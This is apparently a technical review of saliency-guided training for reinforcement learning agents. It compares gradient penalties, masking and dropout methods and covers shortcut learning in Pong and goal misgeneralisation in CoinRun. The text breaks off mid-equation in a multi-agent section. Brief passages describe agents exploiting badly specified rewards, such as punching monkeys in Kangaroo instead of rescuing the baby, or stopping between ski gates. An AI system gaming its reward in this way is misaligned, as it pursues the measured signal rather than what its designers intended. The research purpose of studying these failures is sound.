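Ross and colleagues preferred this to altering the irrelevant pixels during training, because someone would have to choose how to alter them, and the right choice differs between applications. They acknowledge the drawback that a gradient is a "first-order" explanation, which describes the network only for inputs very close to a given image.

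### A step between the training images

Suppose a network's output includes a term that is 5 when a certain background pixel is brighter than 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In the training images, this pixel is always at 0.2 or 0.8. The output is flat around both values, so the gradient is zero on every training image and so is the penalty. Yet changing the pixel from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the output by 5. (A ReLU network can't jump, but it can climb from 0 to 5 between 0.49 and 0.51, which comes to the same thing.)

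Changing the pixel gives a different picture, though the answer depends on what replaces it:

| Quantity in the loss | Pixel at 0.2 | Pixel at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Squared change in output, pixel set to black | 0 | 25 |
| Average squared change, pixel set to a random brightness | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Average squared change, random photograph blended in at half strength | 5 | 5 |

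The last two rows assume that all brightnesses from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Setting the pixel to black reveals the dependence when the pixel is at 0.8 but not when it is at 0.2, because 0 and 0.2 are on the same side of the step. If the pixel were at 0.2 in every training image, blacking it out would never change the output, and the dependence would not appear until something, such as a light being turned on, raised the pixel's brightness past the step.

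The gradient penalty can create such steps as well as miss them. Suppose the pixel predicts the label, so the network does better when its output differs by 5 between dark and bright. If the output rises in a straight line from brightness 0.2 to 0.8, its slope is about 8.3, and the squared gradient is about 69. Training can remove this penalty by flattening the curve at 0.2 and 0.8 and making it steeper in between. The gradient map then no longer shows the pixel, although the network depends on it as much as before.

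*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows this effect in a small trained network. Each input had two coordinates, and the second was irrelevant. With the gradient penalty, the decision boundary ran in the right direction at every training point but curved between them, so the irrelevant coordinate still affected the answer. A strong penalty on the size of the weights, which makes the whole function smoother, straightened the boundary.

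They also analyse the problem mathematically for Gaussian processes, a class of models easier to study than neural networks. Even if the gradient is exactly zero at every training point, the output still changes with the irrelevant feature, and the change becomes small only if the function is very smooth. Requiring that smoothness is a drawback, because a network must also respond sharply to the pixels that matter.

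Each loss therefore constrains the agent's reliance on pixels only for the image changes it measures. A gradient penalty covers tiny changes to the training images. SGQN's consistency loss covers blacking out all the masked-out pixels at once, and SVEA's loss covers blending in a photograph. GABRIL's gaze loss changes no pixels, so it doesn't directly constrain reliance.

In the step example, SGQN would do better than a gradient penalty because its map wrongly shows the background pixel as unimportant. The pixel has zero gradient, so it should drop out of the mask, and it then adds 25 to the consistency loss whenever its value is 0.8. If the map marked the pixel as important, the mask would keep it and the loss would never measure its effect.

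### Changing the pixels instead

Heo and colleagues compared the gradient penalty with training on altered images. They changed only the pixels that people had marked as irrelevant and trained the network to still give the correct label. One version adds random noise, another searches for the most damaging change, and a third calculates bounds on the output that hold for every change within a range.

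They used three datasets with a known false clue. One pairs each digit with a decoy that fills half the picture and reveals the label. In another, the background of a leaf photograph gives away whether the plant is diseased, and in the third, about half the harmless skin lesions have a colourful patch next to them. The table gives the accuracy in percent on the worst-performing group of test images:

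| Training | Decoy digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Bounds on the output | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Most damaging change | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Most damaging change and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

Searching for the most damaging pixel change works better than the gradient penalty on all three datasets. Random noise works worse than the penalty on all three, so altering pixels isn't automatically better than penalizing gradients.

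Heo and colleagues explain the weakness of noise with a linear model. Suppose $D$ irrelevant pixels all equal the label exactly, and one relevant pixel equals the label plus natural noise of variance $1/K$. After training with random noise on the irrelevant pixels, the relevant pixel gets a weight of

$$\frac{K}{D+K}.$$

With $K=10$, that is 0.5 if there are 10 irrelevant pixels and 0.01 if there are 990. Because the noise differs from pixel to pixel, the network can recover the false clue by averaging many pixels, and an agent's background has thousands of pixels. Blacking out the whole background at once should avoid this problem. Using a photograph instead of noise should reduce it, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to change together.

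The decoy digits also give the clearest example of training that corrected the map but not the network. Heo and colleagues measured the gradient on the decoy half of the image. The median was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with the bounds method, almost 3,000 times larger. The two networks had about the same worst-group accuracy, 46.2% with the penalty and 47.6% with the bounds method, even though the gradients suggested that the penalised network had almost stopped using the decoy.

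The penalty shrank the gradient everywhere, including on the digit. The gradient on the decoy was 0.26 times the gradient on the digit with the penalty, and 0.05 times with the bounds method. This probably explains why combining the two kinds of loss works so well on this dataset, since the bounds method keeps the digit's influence large while the penalty suppresses what remains of the decoy's.

Another experiment measured reliance directly, by adding noise to the relevant and irrelevant parts of ordinary photographs and comparing the effects. A higher score means less reliance on the irrelevant parts. The ordinary network scored 47.9, the network trained with the gradient penalty 52.5, and the network trained with the search for damaging changes 58.7. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 88.3% with the gradient penalty and to 93.8% with the search.

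### Do better maps go with better generalisation?

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues initially expected networks with better saliency maps to generalise better. Their first test was an artificial task in which a network had to count crosses in an image. A box in one of the bottom corners indicated the right answer in training but the wrong one in the test. The networks with better maps did generalise better on this task.

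They then tested two tasks on chest X-rays. In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart in scans from two collections. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection, and in the test 90% came from the other, so a network that relied on the source of the scan would do badly. The mask excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections visibly differ. In the second task, the network had to detect pneumonia. The false clue was the direction of the X-ray beam, and the masks were boxes around the diseased areas.

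The table gives the results for both. AUC is the probability that the network gives a sick patient a higher score than a healthy one, so random guessing would give 0.5. Overlap measures how closely the top-ranked pixels of the gradient map match the mask, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Training | Heart AUC | Heart overlap | Pneumonia AUC | Pneumonia overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
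| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

ActDiff penalises the distance between the network's internal features for the full image and for a copy with the irrelevant pixels shuffled. Of the methods compared here, it is the most similar to SGQN's consistency loss. On pneumonia it raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, the largest improvement in the comparison, but the overlap fell slightly. GradMask, a gradient penalty, had the best overlap on pneumonia, but its predictions were no better than chance. Simply shuffling the irrelevant pixels gave the best AUC on the heart task but did not improve the map.

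On real X-rays, a better map did not reliably indicate a better network. The evidence for pneumonia is weaker than it looks, though, because all the maps had low overlap (0.07 to 0.17), which leaves little variation to correlate with AUC. Overlap varied more on the heart task, where ActDiff and GradMask improved both overlap and AUC.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that the false clue may also lie inside the mask. A difference in exposure between two X-ray machines, for example, would be visible in the lungs as well as the shoulders, so no mask could remove it, even if the network used only the area inside the mask.

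Ross and colleagues' penalty did almost nothing on pneumonia and seems to have hurt on the heart task. One possible reason is a quirk of the formula when there are only two classes. If $p$ is the probability of one class and $z$ is the raw score that determines it, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big(\log p+\log(1-p)\big)=(1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}.$$

This is zero at $p=0.5$, however strongly the pixel affects the score. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, which can be nonzero at $p=0.5$. Nobody tested whether this difference explains the gap, and Viviano and colleagues also found some of the methods much harder to tune than others.

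Choosing settings on validation images in which the false clue was already reversed, as in the test, favored the methods being tested. Someone building a real system usually won't have such images, and Ross and colleagues warn that validation data with the same false clue as the training data is a poor guide for choosing settings. The masks can also hurt performance when there's no false clue to remove. When the two X-ray collections were balanced, ActDiff lowered the heart AUC from 0.93 to 0.63.

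### Checking with a different attribution method

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six ways of correcting a network through its explanations. For each trained network they computed a wrong-reason score, which measures how strongly a saliency map highlights the false clue. They did this with three attribution methods, whichever one the training had used. These are some of their results on decoy digits, in percent:

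| Training | Test accuracy | Score by gradient | Score by Grad-CAM | Score by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Penalty on the gradient | 98.8 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Reward for highlighting the right area | 96.6 | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 |

Each penalty scores best under the attribution method used in its training. The gradient penalty scores a perfect 0.0 when measured with the gradient, but 32.1 with LIME. Part of the improvement carries over to the other methods, as one would expect if the network had really changed, and the accuracy confirms that it had. In the last row, the Grad-CAM map got worse while accuracy rose by almost 18 points, so a map score can understate an improvement in the network as well as overstate it.

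Bertoin and colleagues used guided backpropagation both to train their SGQN agents and to inspect them afterwards, so a sharp map from that method is weak evidence that the agents generalise better. Maps from a method not used in training, or a test that replaces the background and records the agents' actions, would be a better check.

On a set of real skin lesion images, the Grad-CAM penalty cut the Grad-CAM score from 35.2 to 0.9, and accuracy stayed at 88.4%. None of the six methods improved accuracy on these images. Friedrich and colleagues count the better maps as a success, which seems too generous. After training against the coloured patches, the gradient-penalised network's map highlighted the dark corners of an image, which were also unrelated to the lesion. The network may have swapped one false clue for another. *MiMu* (2025) cites earlier work in which suppressing one shortcut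 amplified others.

Friedrich and colleagues also ran the kind of control that SGQN's experiments lack, replacing the correct masks with arbitrary ones. For the gradient penalty on decoy digits, the gain in accuracy dropped from 19.9 points to 3.3, so the location of the mask mattered. For CDEP, which penalises the estimated contribution of the marked area, the gain was 18.2 points with correct masks and 17.8 with arbitrary ones, so its benefit on that dataset hardly depended on whether the mask marked the decoy.

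### A map that confirms itself

The masks in all these experiments came from outside the network, whereas SGQN derives its masks from the critic it is training, so a mistake in the saliency map can feed back into the critic.

Consider a critic with two pixels. Pixel $b$ shows the agent's body, and pixel $c$ is a cue that always has the same brightness as $b$ in training. The correct value is simply $b$, and the critic computes

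$$Q=w_b\,b+w_c\,c.$$

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly. Suppose the critic starts with $w_b=0.4$ and $w_c=0.6$. A mask that keeps the pixel with the larger gradient then keeps the cue and blacks out the body. The consistency loss, $(w_b\,b)^2$, pushes $w_b$ towards zero, and the ordinary critic loss raises $w_c$ to keep the sum at 1, so training ends with $w_b=0$ and $w_c=1$.

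Both losses are now zero and the map is as sharp as it can be, but $Q$ no longer depends on the body. A change in the cue initially moved $Q$ by 60% of that change, and now moves it by the full amount. If the critic had started with a weight of 0.6 on the body and 0.4 on the cue, the same training would have removed the cue's influence instead. The consistency loss strengthens whichever input the critic already weights more, whether or not it is the correct one.

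The reward will not correct this, because the ordinary critic loss penalises inaccurate Q-values only when the errors occur in training, and here there are none. The Sonic agents likewise had no incentive to stop using the timer, since they could earn the reward using the scoreboard alone.

The reply works better if the cue is unreliable. Let $c$ equal $b$ plus a random error of variance $v$, and let $b^2$ average 1. While the mask keeps the cue, the total loss is

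$$(w_b+w_c-1)^2+v\,w_c^2+\lambda\,w_b^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the consistency loss. Without the last term, the minimum is at $w_b=1$ and $w_c=0$, so ordinary training would eventually drop even a slightly unreliable cue. With the last term, the minimum has

$$\frac{w_b}{w_c}=\frac{v}{\lambda}.$$

For $v=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, the weights are about 0.08 for the body and 0.83 for the cue. The cue still has the larger gradient, so the mask keeps it and nothing changes. The body has the larger gradient only if $v$ is greater than $\lambda$. In this example, saliency guidance preserves a bad cue that the reward alone would have removed.

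A real critic's input has far more pixels, and its mask keeps thousands of them, so the body and the cue could both fit inside the mask. In that case the consistency loss wouldn't push the critic towards either. The danger is greatest when the mask is small and the cue takes up much of it.

### Can augmentation break the loop?

Augmentation is the other possible remedy, but SGQN uses the overlaid photographs only to predict the mask, not to train the critic. If the mask marks the timer, the encoder just learns to find the timer even when a photograph partly covers it.

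SVEA and SCPL train the critic on overlaid images, which increases the error from relying on any single pixel. However, the overlay affects the body and the cue alike. In the two-pixel example, it adds the same amount of noise to both, so the best weights are equal. A critic with equal weights is better than one that uses only the cue, but half of its response still comes from the cue. The overlay should help more with cues that a photograph easily hides, such as a faint texture, than with bold ones, such as a timer or a brake light.

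Training has to change the cue without changing the body to separate the two. Song and colleagues did this by covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle, but they already knew that the scoreboard was the problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that many methods for removing a shortcut only work if someone has already identified it.

Bertoin and colleagues say that an agent should ignore distracting factors even when these correlate with progress in the task. Their main benchmark mostly doesn't test this, because its training background is fixed. SGQN could therefore score well there and still have a serious feedback problem in other settings. A direct test would add a Sonic-style timer to the walker's training images, scramble the timer at test time, and compare agents trained with and without saliency guidance.

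A network that has learned to rely on a misleading cue can still be corrected if an outside mask is available. Friedrich and colleagues trained networks on decoy images for 50 rounds, until they clearly relied on the decoy, and only then switched on the correction. Four of the six correction methods recovered test accuracy.

### Dropping the most salient features

Three of SGQN's four inventors later proposed a method that does nearly the opposite. In *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) noticed that an image classifier's saliency maps covered whole objects early in training and then narrowed to small details, while the gap between training and test performance widened. Their method, saliency-guided dropout (SGDrop), switches off the most salient features during training so the network has to learn to use others.

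SGDrop works on the encoder's output, $z$, instead of the pixels. It multiplies each feature by its gradient, keeps the positive results as attribution scores, and zeroes the features with the top 1% of scores. In VGG16, that is about 250 of 25,000 features. SGDrop computes the scores with a slow-moving average of the network, which makes training more stable.

These are some of the accuracies on new images, in percent. Imagenette contains photographs in ten classes, and RESISC45 contains satellite images.

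| Training | VGG16, Imagenette | ResNet50, Imagenette | VGG16, RESISC45 | ResNet50, RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.2 | 75.0 | 59.3 | 78.3 |
| Ismail and colleagues' method | 62.7 | 72.6 | 67.5 | 83.7 |
| SGQN's losses | 66.0 | 72.9 | 70.8 | 84.4 |
| SGDrop | 81.0 | 77.5 | 84.6 | 82.8 |

On Imagenette, SGQN's losses, which keep the salient pixels, did slightly worse than ordinary training, while SGDrop, which drops the salient features, did better. On the satellite images, however, SGQN's losses beat SGDrop with ResNet50. SGDrop's gains are much larger for VGG16, an older design, and it did not significantly improve ResNet50 on the full ImageNet dataset.

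The method is also sensitive to the share of features dropped. Dropping 5% instead of 1% reduced VGG16's accuracy on Imagenette to 18%. In the same experiment, the accuracy listed for the usual 1% is 72.6%, not 81.0%, which would cut the gain over ordinary training from 14 points to 5.

SGDrop's results don't prove that SGQN is wrong for agents, because SGDrop's test images resemble the training images, whereas SGQN is meant for scenes with a new background. SGDrop's approach also has some support under larger changes. *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters* (2023) reports that zeroing the most predictive features has worked better than random dropout when the test images come from a different domain.

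In the two-pixel example, SGDrop would push a critic that prefers the cue back towards the body, but it would also push one that prefers the body towards the cue. It spreads reliance over more features without information about which are right, so it limits both the damage from a bad map and the benefit from a good one.

Ross and colleagues also describe a method that needs no annotations. They train one network, mark the pixels with the largest gradients, and train a second network with a penalty on its gradients at those pixels. Repeating this produces several networks that fit the training data for different reasons. On Decoy MNIST, the second network reached normal test accuracy, but by the last round some of the networks were using the grey squares again. The procedure doesn't determine which network to trust, so Ross and colleagues leave that choice to an expert. With agents, the expert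 could also run each network in a scene where the suspected cue no longer matches the task.

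## Does using the right pixels mean having learnt the right behaviour?

A faithful saliency map shows which parts of the image affect the agent's decision, but not how the agent uses them, even when the map marks exactly the objects that matter in the task.

In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Let $b$ be the height of the ball and $p$ the height of the agent's paddle. An agent whose preference for moving up over moving down is $b-p$ follows the ball. An agent with the preference $p-b$ moves away from the ball and misses nearly every shot. The derivatives of these preferences with respect to $b$ and $p$ are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, so a saliency map of their absolute values is the same for both agents.

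A signed map would separate them here, but the signs are hard to interpret in a deep network. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, computed maps for an agent in a platform game and found that deadly buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value of a state. They used only the magnitudes in the end.

### Following the opponent in Pong

In the Atari version of Pong, the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a 99.6% correlation between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent can therefore put its own paddle in the right place by copying the opponent.

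They discovered this with SCoBots, agents built around concept bottlenecks, which force a network to convert its input into terms a person can understand before acting on it. SCoBots start from a list of objects and their positions, compute relations such as the vertical distance between two objects, and use a decision tree to choose an action based on those relations. The tree for Pong compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

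Agents that play from pixels have no such tree to read. Their saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a person would hope. But when Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, repeated the test with a "lazy" opponent that stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. This is one of over 200 altered Atari games in their HackAtari collection. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and these are the results for six algorithms that learn from pixels:

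| Algorithm | Normal Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |

Performance collapses for five of the six agents. IMPALA's barely drops, though it was fairly weak to begin with. Blüml and colleagues suggest several reasons for its robustness but don't test them.

People mostly cope well with such changes. In the same study, about 130 people practised one of 15 games and then played an altered version. Average scores rose on 13 games and fell on two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man.

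The pixel agents could produce these results even if they relied mostly on the ball. Suppose an agent aims its paddle at a weighted average of the ball's height and the opponent's, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In normal play the two heights nearly coincide, so the average works. If the lazy opponent stands 60 pixels away from where the ball arrives, the agent's paddle ends up 18 pixels off and misses, because it is only 16 pixels tall.

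A faithful map of that agent would mark the ball and both paddles, as the published maps do. Delfosse and colleagues say their results call into question the "faithfulness and granularity" of such maps. The complaint about granularity seems right to me, but the evidence against faithfulness is weaker, since the opponent's paddle did matter to the agent and the maps marked it.

### Would pixel guidance have helped in Pong?

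Guidance from the agent's own saliency map probably wouldn't have made it rely on the ball rather than the opponent's paddle. SGQN's mask keeps at least 2% of the input, and the ball and both paddles together cover less of the screen than that. All three would fit inside the mask, so the consistency loss wouldn't favour one over another.

A human map would help only if it left out the opponent. But a person marking the relevant objects has good reason to include the opponent, because a skilled player aims the ball past it. Gaze might work better, since a player presumably watches the ball as it approaches, when the opponent is on the far side of the screen. GABRIL's Atari experiments didn't include Pong, so this is untested.

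There is also evidence that a mask can help without removing the opponent. OCCAM, the method in Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, detects the objects in a frame and hides everything else. Its masks come from an object detector, without any saliency maps. The researchers trained agents on several versions of the input, all with the same algorithm:

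| Input | Normal Pong | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greyscale frames | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Objects on an empty background | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| A white box for each object | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by type of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate layer for each type | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| A list of positions and properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

These agents all have access to the ball and both paddles in normal play, and they all play normal Pong perfectly. But their scores against the lazy opponent range from −21 to 20, so giving an agent the right objects doesn't determine which rule it learns.

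It isn't clear why the masks work so well. Blüml and colleagues argue that masking makes a rule based on the ball easier to learn, because convolutional networks favour local patterns and the ball bounces off the paddle. But the agent with ordinary frames also has a convolutional network, and Pong's background is nearly empty even without masking. In the HackAtari tests, which randomly repeat some of the agent's actions, the agent that saw objects on an empty background scored 12 against the lazy opponent. That is lower than 20, but far better than the −15 the same algorithm scored with ordinary frames.

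### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of each level, the coin is at the far right, and the only reward is for collecting the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

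Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new environment, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue an unintended goal, so it earns little reward. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

Their formal definition compares two models of the agent's path $\tau$. In the model $p_{\text{agt}}$, the path comes from something that pursues one of many possible goals. In $p_{\text{dev}}$, it comes from an arbitrary policy with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation means that the test reward is low and that, on average,

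$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old position had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the goal model and 30 under the other model (lower means more probable). A policy that wandered when it started in an unfamiliar place had values of 72 under the goal model and 69 under the other, so the definition correctly classifies it as a failure of capability. The calculation is impractical in larger environments, so the diagnosis for CoinRun is based on watching what the agent does.

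Counting collected coins can be misleading, because an agent that runs to the right picks up many by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The 3.63-point difference may simply come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

### What the maps showed in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues used the plain gradient to map what the critic's value depended on. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. This was a useful clue, but they point out that the coin could still have mattered somewhat, so they compared the critic's values for 950 images with and without a visible coin. Values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

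They also made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal should have stayed there. Instead, the actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The critic had apparently learnt to value the wall, while the actor had learnt to go right.

A rule like "go right" might not appear in a saliency map. Suppose the actor's preference for moving right over standing still is $2-3h$, where $h$ measures how close a hazard is. The gradient highlights the hazard, which looks reasonable because an agent seeking the coin must avoid hazards too. But the agent's actual goal of going right is in the constant 2, which doesn't depend on any pixel.

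SGQN's consistency loss couldn't remove such a constant either, because masking the image doesn't change it. A human map that marks the coin could train the network to respond to the coin, but going right and going to the coin earn the same reward in every training level, so the reward wouldn't train the actor to change direction for it. Adding a loss that requires the critic's value to fall when the coin disappears might at least correct the critic. Langosco and colleagues didn't try saliency guidance, so all of this is inference.

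Another of their experiments shows an even simpler limit. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. During training, the line's colour and shape occupied the same pixels, so the agent couldn't have learnt which of them mattered even from a perfect mask around the line.

### Other ways to correct the rule

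The most direct remedy is to break the correlation during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that even varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to cope with coins anywhere.

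An agent's reliance on the goal's location was harder to remove in mazes. When the goal was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary its position over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on it. Each of their training runs took about 30 hours on a graphics card, but moving a coin adds almost no time. It is harder to know which correlation to break, and to break it outside a simulator.

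Object masks don't require anyone to identify the shortcut. Most of the OCCAM agents trained in 2 to 4 hours per run, and the version with a layer for each type of object took 6 to 10 hours. The masks handle colour changes well. In the HackAtari version of Boxing with a red player, the agent that saw ordinary frames fell from 99 points to −1, while the one that saw white boxes stayed at 96.

But masks can remove something the agent needs. In River Raid, where the player flies along a river, OCCAM's masks remove the river as part of the background. The agent that saw objects on an empty background still scored 7,939 in the normal game, about the same as the agent that saw ordinary frames, apparently because it had learnt the river's course by playing. When the course changed, it scored only 2,904, while the agent that could see the river scored 6,689. A saliency map that wrongly left out the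 river could cause the same problem.

With concept bottlenecks, a person can correct the rule itself. After the decision tree exposed the problem in Pong, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects the agent could use. The new agent could play with the opponent hidden, and it scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before. Covering the Sonic scoreboard was a similar fix, but there the clue came from a saliency map instead of a decision tree.

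SCoBots trained faster than pixel agents on average (7.5 hours compared with 10.8), but they got nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory, whereas a robot would have to detect objects from camera images. The method also lacks a good way to represent mazes, and human corrections can lower performance. In Boxing, the agent scored 97.1 with all the available concepts and 69.0 after the researchers removed those they considered unnecessary, including the objects' previous positions.

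Sometimes agents learn the wrong behaviour because the reward is badly specified, rather than through goal misgeneralisation. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo, but agents earn more by staying on the ground floor and punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the baby, and the agent then completed the level. A similar fix in a skiing game went wrong at first. The agent got a reward based on its distance to the two flags of a gate and learnt to stop between them, so it needed another reward for speed.

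Breaking the correlation looks like the best option when training scenes are easy to change, because training then favours the intended rule. Concept bottlenecks are more useful for finding the problem. Pixel guidance could help with either, but the evidence from Pong and CoinRun gives little reason to rely on it alone.

### How to test a saliency-guided agent

Someone overseeing a saliency-guided agent could combine these experiments into a single test. Before running it, they should write down what the saliency map suggests the agent will do, in the spirit of Atrey and colleagues' tests, so that they can't fit the explanation to the result. They should also check that the altered task is still playable, by letting people try it or training a new agent on it.

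Changing one object at a time can show which objects an agent's behaviour depends on. In Pong, the tester can move the ball by 40 pixels, leave the opponent in place, and see where the agent's paddle goes. If the paddle's final position shifts by 28 pixels, the ball has a weight of about 0.7 in the agent's rule. Moving only the opponent then shows whether the opponent accounts for the rest. An agent that has learnt the intended rule should follow the ball and barely react to the opponent.

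One test is to move the goal, which in CoinRun is the coin, and compare the agent with a policy that can't see it. The comparison needs many levels. Each agent would have to play about 1,500 for a gap between 59% and 55.5% to exceed two standard errors. Placing coins where the agent must turn back or leave its usual path also helps, because it can't collect those in passing.

**Testing for a suspected shortcut requires making it misleading as well as hiding it.** Four of the OCCAM agents scored a perfect 21 with the opponent hidden, but three scored only 8 to 12 when it was visible and standing still. These three could evidently play without seeing the opponent, but it still misled them when visible.

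For comparison, the tester also needs agents trained with random masks, a control missing from SGQN's experiments, and agents trained without masks. Each kind should have several training runs, because agents that score the same in training can learn different rules.

The possible outcomes have different implications:

| Outcome | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The agent follows the moved goal and isn't misled by the shortcut | It has learnt the intended rule, at least for these changes |
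| It copes when the shortcut is hidden but fails when it is misleading | It still uses the shortcut when it can |
| It skilfully reaches the goal's old position | Goal misgeneralisation |
| It gets stuck or behaves erratically | A failure of capability, which reveals little about its goal |
| The saliency-guided agent passes and the random-mask agent fails | The choice of pixels made the difference |
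| Both pass, but the ordinary agent fails | Training with missing pixels may be enough, whichever pixels they are |
| Both fail | Neither kind of mask corrected the rule |
| The saliency-guided agent fails and the random-mask agent passes | The saliency map may have reinforced the shortcut |

If the agent fails even though its saliency map marked all the right objects, the map should not count as evidence that the agent is safe to use. If it passes, the result applies only to the shortcuts the tester thought of. Blüml and colleagues warn that developers may also end up fitting their agents to the known HackAtari variations, so the tester should keep some changes secret until training is finished.

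## Does saliency guidance carry over to settings with several agents?

In Pong, only one agent learns, and a tester can freeze or hide its opponent like any other object. Robots that share a warehouse may all be learning at once, and a designer could use saliency guidance with them in several ways. The designer could apply the guidance loss while the robots learn together, train one robot with guidance and then place it among partners it has never met, or use one person's attention to guide the whole team. Success in one of these cases wouldn't imply success in the others.

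No published study appears to have tested saliency-guided training with several agents that learn from pixels. Bertoin and colleagues say that SGQN works with any deep reinforcement learning algorithm that uses approximate value iteration, which would include many multi-agent algorithms. But the published results for SGQN and SCPL, including those in CARLA, are all for a single learning agent. The closest multi-agent experiments use related ideas on simpler inputs, so they are only indirect evidence about pixels.

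### A partner is not scenery

A background video and another robot both create motion in the image, but only the robot can matter to the task. The agent needs to know where the other robot is if both are heading for the same doorway, but can ignore it if it is parked in a corner.

Which of the partner's features matter depends on the partner's policy. Suppose a robot's partner has a lamp. The lamp is irrelevant if the partner always gives way at the doorway, but it is one of the most important things in view if the partner gives way only when the lamp is green. When both robots are learning, the partner's policy can change, so the lamp can go from irrelevant to important during training.

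A small calculation shows how this could cause trouble for SGQN's consistency loss. Let $p$ be a feature of the partner, scaled so that $p^2$ averages 1, and let the correct Q-value contain the term $kp$. The number $k$ depends on the partner's policy. Say it is 0 while the partner moves at random and 1 once the partner has learnt to head for the doorway. The critic uses a weight $w$ in place of $k$. While the mask leaves the partner out, the loss for this term is

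$$(w-k)^2+\lambda w^2,\qquad\text{with its minimum at}\qquad w=\frac{k}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the critic gives the partner half the weight it should. Suppose a pixel needs a gradient above 0.6 to enter the mask. When $k$ rises from 0 to 1, $w$ rises only to 0.5, whereas it would have reached 1 without guidance. The partner therefore stays outside the mask, and the consistency loss keeps holding $w$ down.

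The opposite change is harmless. If the partner is inside the mask and stops mattering, the consistency loss doesn't affect $w$, and the ordinary critic loss brings $w$ back to 0. So in this example, guidance slows the agent's learning only when a partner starts to matter. A real mask includes thousands of pixels, and its threshold moves with the other gradients, so a large partner close by might be included anyway.

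The replay buffer could add to the delay. Its older images show partners following policies they no longer use. A critic that trains on these images learns partly about behaviour that no longer occurs, and its saliency map would reflect that.

### One value for the whole team

Cooperative agents often share a single reward. In that case, many algorithms learn a team value $Q_{tot}$ built from the agents' individual Q-values. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the best-known designs. VDN (value decomposition networks) adds up the individual values. QMIX allows other combinations, provided that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. *Qatten* (2020) combines the individual values using learnt weights that depend on the state of the environment.

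In the simplest weighted version, with weight $c_i$ for agent $i$,

$$Q_{tot}=\sum_i c_i\,Q_i(o_i,a_i)\qquad\text{and so}\qquad\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial o_i}=c_i\,\frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial o_i}.$$

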